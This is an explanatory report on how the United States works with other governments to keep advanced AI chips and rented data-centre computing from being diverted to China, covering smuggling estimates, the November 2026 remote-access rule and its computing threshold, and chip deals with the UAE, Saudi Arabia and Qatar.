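# Partnerships between the United States and other countries to keep overseas AI chips and data centres from diversion

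## What is diversion, and why does preventing it need other governments?

American companies design most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and data centres in many countries use them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of these chips to China. It also wants to stop the chips, or the computing they provide, from reaching restricted companies through third countries. American officials cannot inspect warehouses or shipments in places such as Malaysia and Dubai on their own authority, so the United States makes agreements with other governments that offer access to chips in exchange for safeguards.

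Those agreements are meant to prevent diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips, or of the computing they provide, to a person or use that US rules do not allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### Chips, data centres and three kinds of movement

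An advanced chip is an AI processor that exceeds the performance limits in the EAR, or a server containing one. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, export-control specialists said the controls start at about the level of Nvidia's A100 and that a data-centre chip costs around $30,000. Nvidia's later H100, H200 and B200 are more powerful.

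Some buyers get their chips directly from Nvidia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes others who buy from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or from one of many small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. A chip may therefore have had several owners before anyone switches it on.

The company that runs a data centre, called its operator, can use the chips itself or rent them out. A customer who rents them sends a program and data over the network, the chips run the program, and the customer downloads the result and pays for the time used. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that many firms build and run leading AI systems this way without importing any chips.

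US law has separate terms for the ways a chip can move. In BIS's regulations, an export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a server sent from California to Singapore. A re-export, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when the owner trucks that server to a buyer in Malaysia. A transfer within a country is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country, such as when the Malaysian buyer sells the server to another local firm. Any of the three may need a licence. Logging in to the server from Shanghai is not an export, re-export or transfer, because no item has moved.

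### Three routes

The oldest route is onward shipment. Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 servers and tells the seller that it is building a data centre for Malaysian banks. The company has no building, and when the servers arrive it changes the labels on the crates and sends them to Hong Kong. Real cases are similar. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they use overseas shell companies and label shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

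Other buyers never need to ship anything to China. Suppose a Shanghai software company sets up a subsidiary in Jakarta, which buys 1,000 chips and installs them there. The location is permitted, but under US rules the subsidiary is a restricted-country company, meaning that it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Shanghai company can hide the link by putting the shares in a local director's name. Such buyers do not always keep the chips, either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

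Remote access is harder to detect. A Malaysian-owned operator in the state of Johor might have 8,000 chips and rent 6,000 of them for six months to a marketing firm in Singapore, which gives the login to an AI developer in Beijing. The developer trains a model and downloads it. An inspector who visited before, during and after the rental would find all 8,000 chips each time, in the right racks and with the right serial numbers. A device that reported each chip's location would also show nothing wrong. The evidence would all be in the customer records, which show who held the account, who paid, who owned the payer, and how much computing the account used.

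Using chips abroad does not always require a network connection. In June, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. If the report is true, the engineers did this without taking any chips out of Malaysia.

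For years such rentals were mostly lawful. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), a Chinese company could generally rent the chips as long as neither their owner nor the owner's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Much remote access therefore did not count as diversion until 19 November 2026, when a licence requirement took effect for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies from restricted countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

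Renting leaves the operator with some control. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter use for billing and can cut a customer off at once, which nobody can do with a server that has been smuggled into China. They also expect renting and smuggling to act as substitutes. If renting becomes harder, companies that used to rent have more reason to buy, and some will buy from smugglers.

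### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published figures are estimates from models based on press reports, court papers and online advertisements. They cover only physical smuggling.

The best-known early estimate, from CNAS, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips would have supplied around a tenth of China's capacity for training AI models. The CNAS researchers started from reports by six news outlets and 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. They simulated two kinds of smuggling many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad as a front, buy in bulk from server builders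 and ship part of the stock to China.

The fullest newer estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate of the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing in China.

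Epoch AI estimated that figure in two ways. First, its researchers added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by each one's likely annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, which gave 700,000.

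For comparison, Epoch AI set its figures beside those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. In plain chip counts they are:

| Estimate | Years | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Zakaria began from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its model of the Chinese grey market largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's supply-side figure also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which its researchers estimated at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. They chose that range partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

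Two cases make up about 90% of the allegations on Epoch AI's list. One is the American prosecution of people tied to Super Micro, over servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages in it as suggesting that at least half of the chips did. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose missing chips Nvidia has since said it "substantially" accounted for. The list's total could also be too low. Grunewald cites a later press report, based on two people's accounts, that a single broker helped to move about 240,000 banned chips into China, about 50% more than the roughly 157,000 on Epoch AI's whole list. Some of those may be the same chips.

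Customs statistics provide a way to check reports of smuggling without relying on journalists' sources. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. False declarations in Malaysia would produce such a gap, so it is consistent with large-scale smuggling. It does not prove smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording a product's origin, and many servers contain no restricted chips.

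The firmly documented amount is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched shipping and procurement records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

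There is decent evidence that smuggling is large, in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but not for any single number. The smuggling figures also leave out rented computing, which may matter as much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to Chinese companies' own production and to remote access abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Even if an agreement ended smuggling entirely, China could still have much of that computing.

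### What US law can and cannot do abroad

A chip remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. In the US government phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote, "the law follows the goods". A reseller in Bangkok who ships a controlled server to China without a licence breaks US law, even if no American is involved in the sale. BIS can impose a civil penalty on the reseller on its own, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But arresting the reseller in Thailand and bringing them to the United States for trial requires extradition, which is Thailand's decision.

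The United States can more easily enforce its rules against American sellers, but their responsibility diminishes as a chip is resold. Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller does only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, a seller cannot deliberately avoid finding out, and it must ask questions when it sees warning signs. But after two or three resales, the invoices and emails needed to prove a case belong to foreign companies and are kept abroad.

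American investigators have no right to collect that evidence themselves. They cannot enter a data centre against the wishes of the operator and the host government, seize a crate at a foreign airport, or force a foreign warehouse manager to testify. BIS can read the declarations that exporters file when goods leave the United States, but it has no right to see those that traders file with Malaysian customs, which could explain the $3 billion gap. A licence can require an operator to admit inspectors, but if the operator keeps them out, the United States can only penalise it or refuse to send more chips. A bigger budget would let BIS hire more investigators but would not give them any of these powers.

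The host government has the powers to act, but it can use them only if its own law gives it a reason to. Breaking US export rules is not automatically a crime in other countries. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Singapore used its own fraud law in 2025 to charge three men over servers that press reports linked to Nvidia chips.

Malaysia, as a host country, has seized AI servers in cases where no American official could have ordered the seizure. According to Fortune (2025), its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". Later that year Malaysia began to require permits for shipments of American AI chips, which gave its customs officers a Malaysian rule to enforce. In June 2026, according to The Straits Times'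 *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for elsewhere in Asia. In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure, of servers declared as electric components. But the two shipments together were worth less than a hundredth of the gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025.

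### Chips in exchange for safeguards

The United States can approve or refuse the chips that a host country wants for its data centres. In a partnership, it grants approval in exchange for access to shipments, buildings and records, which the host has the power to provide.

The Biden administration tried to write this exchange into a single worldwide rule in January 2025. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's purpose as giving access to the most advanced American AI to companies and destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". An operator that won advance approval could import chips in large numbers. In return, according to the ChinaTalk discussion, it had to account for every chip twice a year, meet security standards and accept inspections by BIS. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and turned to deals with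 individual countries, but the exchange stayed much the same.

American leverage in such a deal comes mostly from chips not yet delivered. A government that expects another 100,000 chips next year has good reason to investigate a suspicious warehouse. It has less reason to do so once it has all the chips it wants or can get them from another supplier.

There are three kinds of safeguards. Customer checks establish who is buying or renting, who owns that company and what it plans to do. They are the main defence against disguised subsidiaries and hidden remote users. Audits compare an operator's records with what is in the building, and can extend to its customer accounts. In joint enforcement, the two governments share customs data and intelligence, stop shipments and prosecute the people responsible in whichever country can reach them.

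## What do US export rules require of data centres abroad?

US export rules apply to a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil even if its government has signed no agreement with the United States. A host government can gain relief from those rules through an agreement, so the exact terms of the rules matter.

As of December 2026, a company needs a licence to sell advanced chips abroad if the chips are going to a country on a US list, if the buyer is a company from a restricted country, wherever it operates, or if the buyer plans to rent a large amount of computing to such companies. BIS added the third requirement on 19 November 2026, and on the same day it put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the list.

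The rules also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and a server can travel from there to Johor without passing through an American port. The United States claims authority over such goods through its "foreign direct product" rules, which cover items that foreign factories make with American technology, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

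### How the rules came to cover rented chips

For years BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took a similar view of foreign customers using software on American servers, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. These opinions still stood when the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, so Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could no longer buy.

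BIS first dealt with a different gap: Chinese companies could buy chips for their foreign offices. In the Federal Register (2023), BIS argued that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputing capacity for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply the chips to a company from a restricted country, wherever in the world it received them. That covered the Shanghai software company's subsidiary in Jakarta. But if an Indonesian company bought the chips and rented them to the same subsidiary, the seller still needed no licence.

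BIS then made the headquarters requirement less clear, apparently by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, absorbed the requirement for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new obligations, but it left the text in the regulations. In February 2026 Morgan Lewis called this "regulatory purgatory", since any administration could have started enforcing the rule again. Exporters began to ask BIS whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed along with the new obligations.

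On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the Singapore office of a Chinese company, just as it would to supply the parent. BIS added that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. The guidance covered only who receives chips, and renting them stayed outside the licence requirement for almost six more months.

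### What section 744.24 requires

The November rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule, which is unusual. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

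Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies from restricted countries. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows the old opinions without overturning them. A data centre can still rent a small number of chips to a Chinese company without a licence.

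This requirement applies wherever the data centre is. Some press reports got this wrong, including Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), which describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. Shipments to China already needed a licence, and the new section is aimed at data centres everywhere else that have Chinese customers.

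BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, applies the requirement to both direct and indirect access. The Beijing developer that used the Johor chips through a Singapore marketing firm is an indirect user, so its computing counts under the requirement. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on who owns or controls them.

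"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. Since 1996, according to Morgan Lewis, it has included having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable. In July 2025 BIS settled with an exporter on this basis, alongside a criminal guilty plea, and the company's penalty was $140 million.

BIS published a list of warning signs in May 2025. One is a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are headquartered outside China. Another is a data centre that cannot show it has the electricity, cooling or floor space for the chips it has ordered. Morgan Lewis warns that a signed promise from the customer may not be enough if other evidence contradicts it.

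A supplier is judged by what it knew at the time of the sale. Suppose Dell ships 2,000 H100s to a Thai operator after careful checks, and a year later the operator rents them all to a company in Shenzhen. Dell has done nothing wrong, but the Thai operator now needs its own licence because the change of use counts as a transfer. Whoever makes the change must get the licence, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

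Others can also be liable under General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the EAR, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing of a violation connected with it. A bank that lends against the Thai operator's servers, or a contractor that repairs them, could break US law if it knew of such a violation.

The EAR normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. A company cannot use this exemption for a machine containing the chips if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

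#### Exceptions and existing customers

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, so an operator that relies on it needs to know how they are used as well as who the customer is, because chips used to rank videos could later be used to train a language model.

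Data centres that were already providing significant computing to restricted-country companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which could cut off a growing cloud company's supply of American chips. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

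BIS will judge licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, so an operator with a large Chinese customer cannot tell from the rule whether it can keep that customer.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

Computing becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide restricted-country companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96).

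Newer chips exceed the threshold in smaller numbers. In January 2026 BIS (2026) adopted a case-by-case licensing policy for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It would take 572 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 B200s would exceed the threshold.

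At eight chips per server, 758 H100s fill 95 servers. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $23 million, which is a large purchase but a small data centre by current standards. If the 6,000 chips in the Johor example were H100s, they would total about 95 million TPP, eight times the threshold.

The threshold is also low compared with earlier guidance. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to check data centres of 10 megawatts or more more carefully, because those could supply enough computing to train AI models for Chinese companies. The 95 H100 servers that meet the new threshold draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. The older figure covers the whole building and the new one only the part that restricted-country companies use, but many operators too small to attract attention under the old guidance now have to count the computing those companies use.

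#### What counts towards the total

The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

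This definition doesn't count unconnected sites together, so a developer in Beijing could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators without any of the five reaching the threshold. Training one large model across the five sites would be slow and awkward, but using them to answer users' questions with a finished model would be easy, because each site could run its own copy. No single operator would see that the developer was renting 3,500 chips in total, so only someone with access to several companies' customer records could spot the pattern.

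It is also unclear whether an operator has to add up the use of separate customers. Wiley describes the threshold as computing provided to "an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, Wiley's wording could mean that none of them counts as significant, but under Morrison Foerster's they are together well over the limit. A cautious operator will count their use together.

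TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to depend on how many chips customers can use at once, not how long they use them. A Chinese company that used 700 H100s continuously for a year would get far more computing than one that used 800 for a week, but only the second would take its supplier over the limit.

### The five countries

Under the other main part of the rule, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The licence requirement depends on the item and its destination, whatever the seller knows about the customer, so a seller cannot plead ignorance as it might under section 744.24.

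These five join a much longer list. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries: those the United States treats as national-security risks, those it treats as missile-technology risks, and those under an arms embargo. The Gulf states are in the missile-technology group. Most other countries, including Germany and Japan, face no general licence requirement, because BIS has formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's requirement, which would have applied worldwide.

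Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States do not need a licence for the five countries. The exporter has to report these shipments every month, according to Stan. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. This makes some sense for enforcement, since American investigators can demand records from a parent company in the United States, but it also gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones.

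The exclusion does not cover section 744.24, so an American company in Malaysia that rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers faces the same requirements under that section as anyone else. The table shows how the requirements combine if nobody involved is on a US blacklist.

| Location | Operator | Main customers | Licence for the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German | German companies | No |
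| Germany | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Any | Yes, because of the operator's parent |
| Germany | German | Chinese company using 500 H100s | No |
| Germany | German | Chinese company using 1,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | American | Malaysian companies | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysia | American | Chinese company using 1,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |

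BIS has warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also blacklist the people and companies involved. A government outside the five therefore risks these penalties even if its companies can buy chips freely today.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

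In the rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that gave remote access to companies from restricted countries. If those data centres needed licences they never had, BIS could seek penalties from the companies behind them. General Prohibition 10 would then also create legal risk for anyone who finances, services or uses the chips.

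The opinions from 2009 and 2014 are the operators' best defence. Wiley reads them to mean that, before the November rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving customers remote access to chips, even in places where sending the chips themselves would have required a licence.

BIS has some grounds for calling the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". Under those controls, a seller already needed a licence to export chips "for" a company from a restricted country. If an operator built a data centre around a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were for that tenant from the start. BIS had also warned operators in May 2025 that chips used to train AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China, and such uses already needed a licence.

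Those arguments might succeed against a purpose-built site or a customer with known military ties, but they are weak against ordinary rentals. BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its rules, and if the earlier law had already covered these rentals, section 744.24 would have added little.

Congress could make the law on future rentals firmer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, without tying each case to the export or transfer of a chip. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The November rule does not depend on the bill. Johnson reports that the department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for issuing the rule without advance notice and comment.

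The bill would still make a difference. An operator in Thailand might argue in court that signing up a new customer transfers nothing, since the servers have not moved and the operator still owns them. A law that covered access itself would rule out that argument. It would also be harder to undo than a rule, which BIS can amend or withdraw on its own. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party still welcomed the rule, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

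### How to get permission

Exporters ordinarily get permission through an individual licence, which is still available. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS approves the application, refuses it or approves it with conditions. Data centre operators buy chips in many batches over several years, often from more than one supplier, and may need a new licence each time. The exporter also depends on the operator for information about the site and its customers, and Morgan Lewis advises operators to specify in their contracts who will provide it.

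BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened its existing validated end user programme to data centres. Under this programme, BIS approves a foreign site in advance so that exporters can ship to it without separate licences.

An applicant has to satisfy the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an applicant may also have to accept on-site reviews, commit to extensive physical and computer security, and send regular reports. The United States may also ask the host government for assurances. If the application succeeds, BIS lists the data centre by name and location in the EAR.

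In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule split the programme into two statuses. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get "universal" status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere under one approval. Other companies could get "national" status, which let them build only in specified places. Neither status could be used in a country under a US arms embargo.

The programme was still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces them. An applicant needed a good record, or at least a credible plan, on security, US export law and human rights. Neither the applicant nor its parents and subsidiaries could have ties to military or military-intelligence users.

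The programme's current form is less certain. The November rule repeals the Diffusion Rule's changes. That repeal should remove the split between universal and national status and leave something close to the 2024 version. But the rule also amends the part of the EAR that contains the programme, and neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions data-centre validated end users. An operator seeking this status would be wise to ask BIS before preparing an application.

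BIS can also approve recipients by naming them in the EAR. The regulations list government bodies and companies in the United Arab Emirates that can receive advanced chips without a licence.

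## What has the United States agreed with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar all want to become centres of AI computing, and each has negotiated its own access to American chips. A US regulation lets named buyers import chips into the UAE without a licence. Saudi Arabia has an approval for one company, and Qatar has a government-to-government deal that includes a quota.

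The Commerce Department has usually announced how many chips it will allow and who may receive them, but it has published very little about the security terms. The table covers the three arrangements in which the department named the recipients.

| | Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Qatar deal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive chips | G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud unit Core42 and eight American companies | QAI and American operators in Qatar |
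| How many | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or the equivalent, for each company | No limit | Up to 100,000 for QAI and 200,000 for American operators, through 2028 |
| Security terms | "Rigorous" security and reporting requirements, unpublished | The general limits in the EAR | Customer checks and limits on physical and remote access, details unpublished |
| Who monitors | BIS | BIS, working with UAE authorities | BIS |
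| What the partner gives | Nothing specified in the announcement | A renewed promise of matching investment in the United States | Nothing specified in the announcement |

### Microsoft and G42

The first arrangement was between two companies. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI systems, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. American officials and members of Congress had worried about G42's ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei.

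To address those worries, Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The two companies are the parties to it, and they drew it up in consultation with both governments. The text is not public. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without going to the UAE's courts.

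This made Microsoft the main monitor of G42. The US government can demand records from Microsoft much more easily than from G42, but Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42.

The agreement did not authorise any chip exports, so Microsoft still needed export licences. In November 2025 the company said it had brought chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s into the UAE during the Biden administration. The Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. These chips were for Microsoft's own operations in the country.

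### The May 2025 framework

The US and UAE governments made their own agreement on 15 May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the state investment company Mubadala, signed an agreement to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first part, a 1-gigawatt data centre, and names G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. The campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States.

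Reuters reported that under the framework, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. But the official announcements did not commit the United States to any number. The reported amount is plausible for the campus. A current Nvidia chip and its share of the server around it draw roughly 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips.

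The White House said that, in return, the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE would also bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. The White House did not explain how anyone would inspect the campus or its customer records.

The framework did not license any chips either. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved the first sales, for American companies' projects, after the UAE made firm plans for its matching investment. If that report is right, the United States used the licences to secure the investment as well as the safeguards.

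### The approvals of November 2025

G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025, at the same time as Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300s, or the equivalent, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The number of chips this covers is not entirely clear. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines an ordinary processor with two AI chips, so 35,000 GB300s could contain 70,000 AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) values 35,000 of them at about $1 billion, or less than $29,000 each, a price that fits single chips better than two-chip modules.

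Each approval covered 35,000 chips, a small number compared with the companies' plans. G42's chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the Abu Dhabi campus's first gigawatt. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times what it could now import. It was also planning a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both buyers would need further approvals to carry out their plans, which gave them a reason to keep to the terms.

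The terms are secret. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. It also said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so some details may still have been undecided when it announced the approvals.

The department did not tie the approvals to any payment or investment. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), however, the UAE's ambassador in Washington pointed to UAE investment in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories.

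#### Saudi Arabia since then

Humain's approval followed a wider AI agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia, signed the same week. The House Republican Policy Committee says the agreement includes safeguards for US technology, but the two governments have not published any rules for inspections or customer checks under it.

Saudi Arabia does not seem to have made a later chip agreement with the United States. Saudi buyers still generally need a licence for advanced chips.

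In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts of computing to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 2 kilowatts a chip, 84 megawatts would run around 42,000 chips, more than Humain's published allowance, although the American customer's chips may come under a separate licence.

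### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from individual licences to a standing regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It is the only Gulf arrangement whose legal text is public.

The EAR sort countries into groups that determine how easily exporters can ship to them. The UAE had been in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons risks, and D:4, for missile-technology risks. BIS moved it from both groups to A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes A:5 as the group with the most favourable access to licence exceptions. A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a licence if the shipment meets certain conditions.

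The firm also corrects press reports that the rule made military goods, satellites and AI hardware licence-free for the whole country. BIS made more licence exceptions available but left the licence requirements in place.

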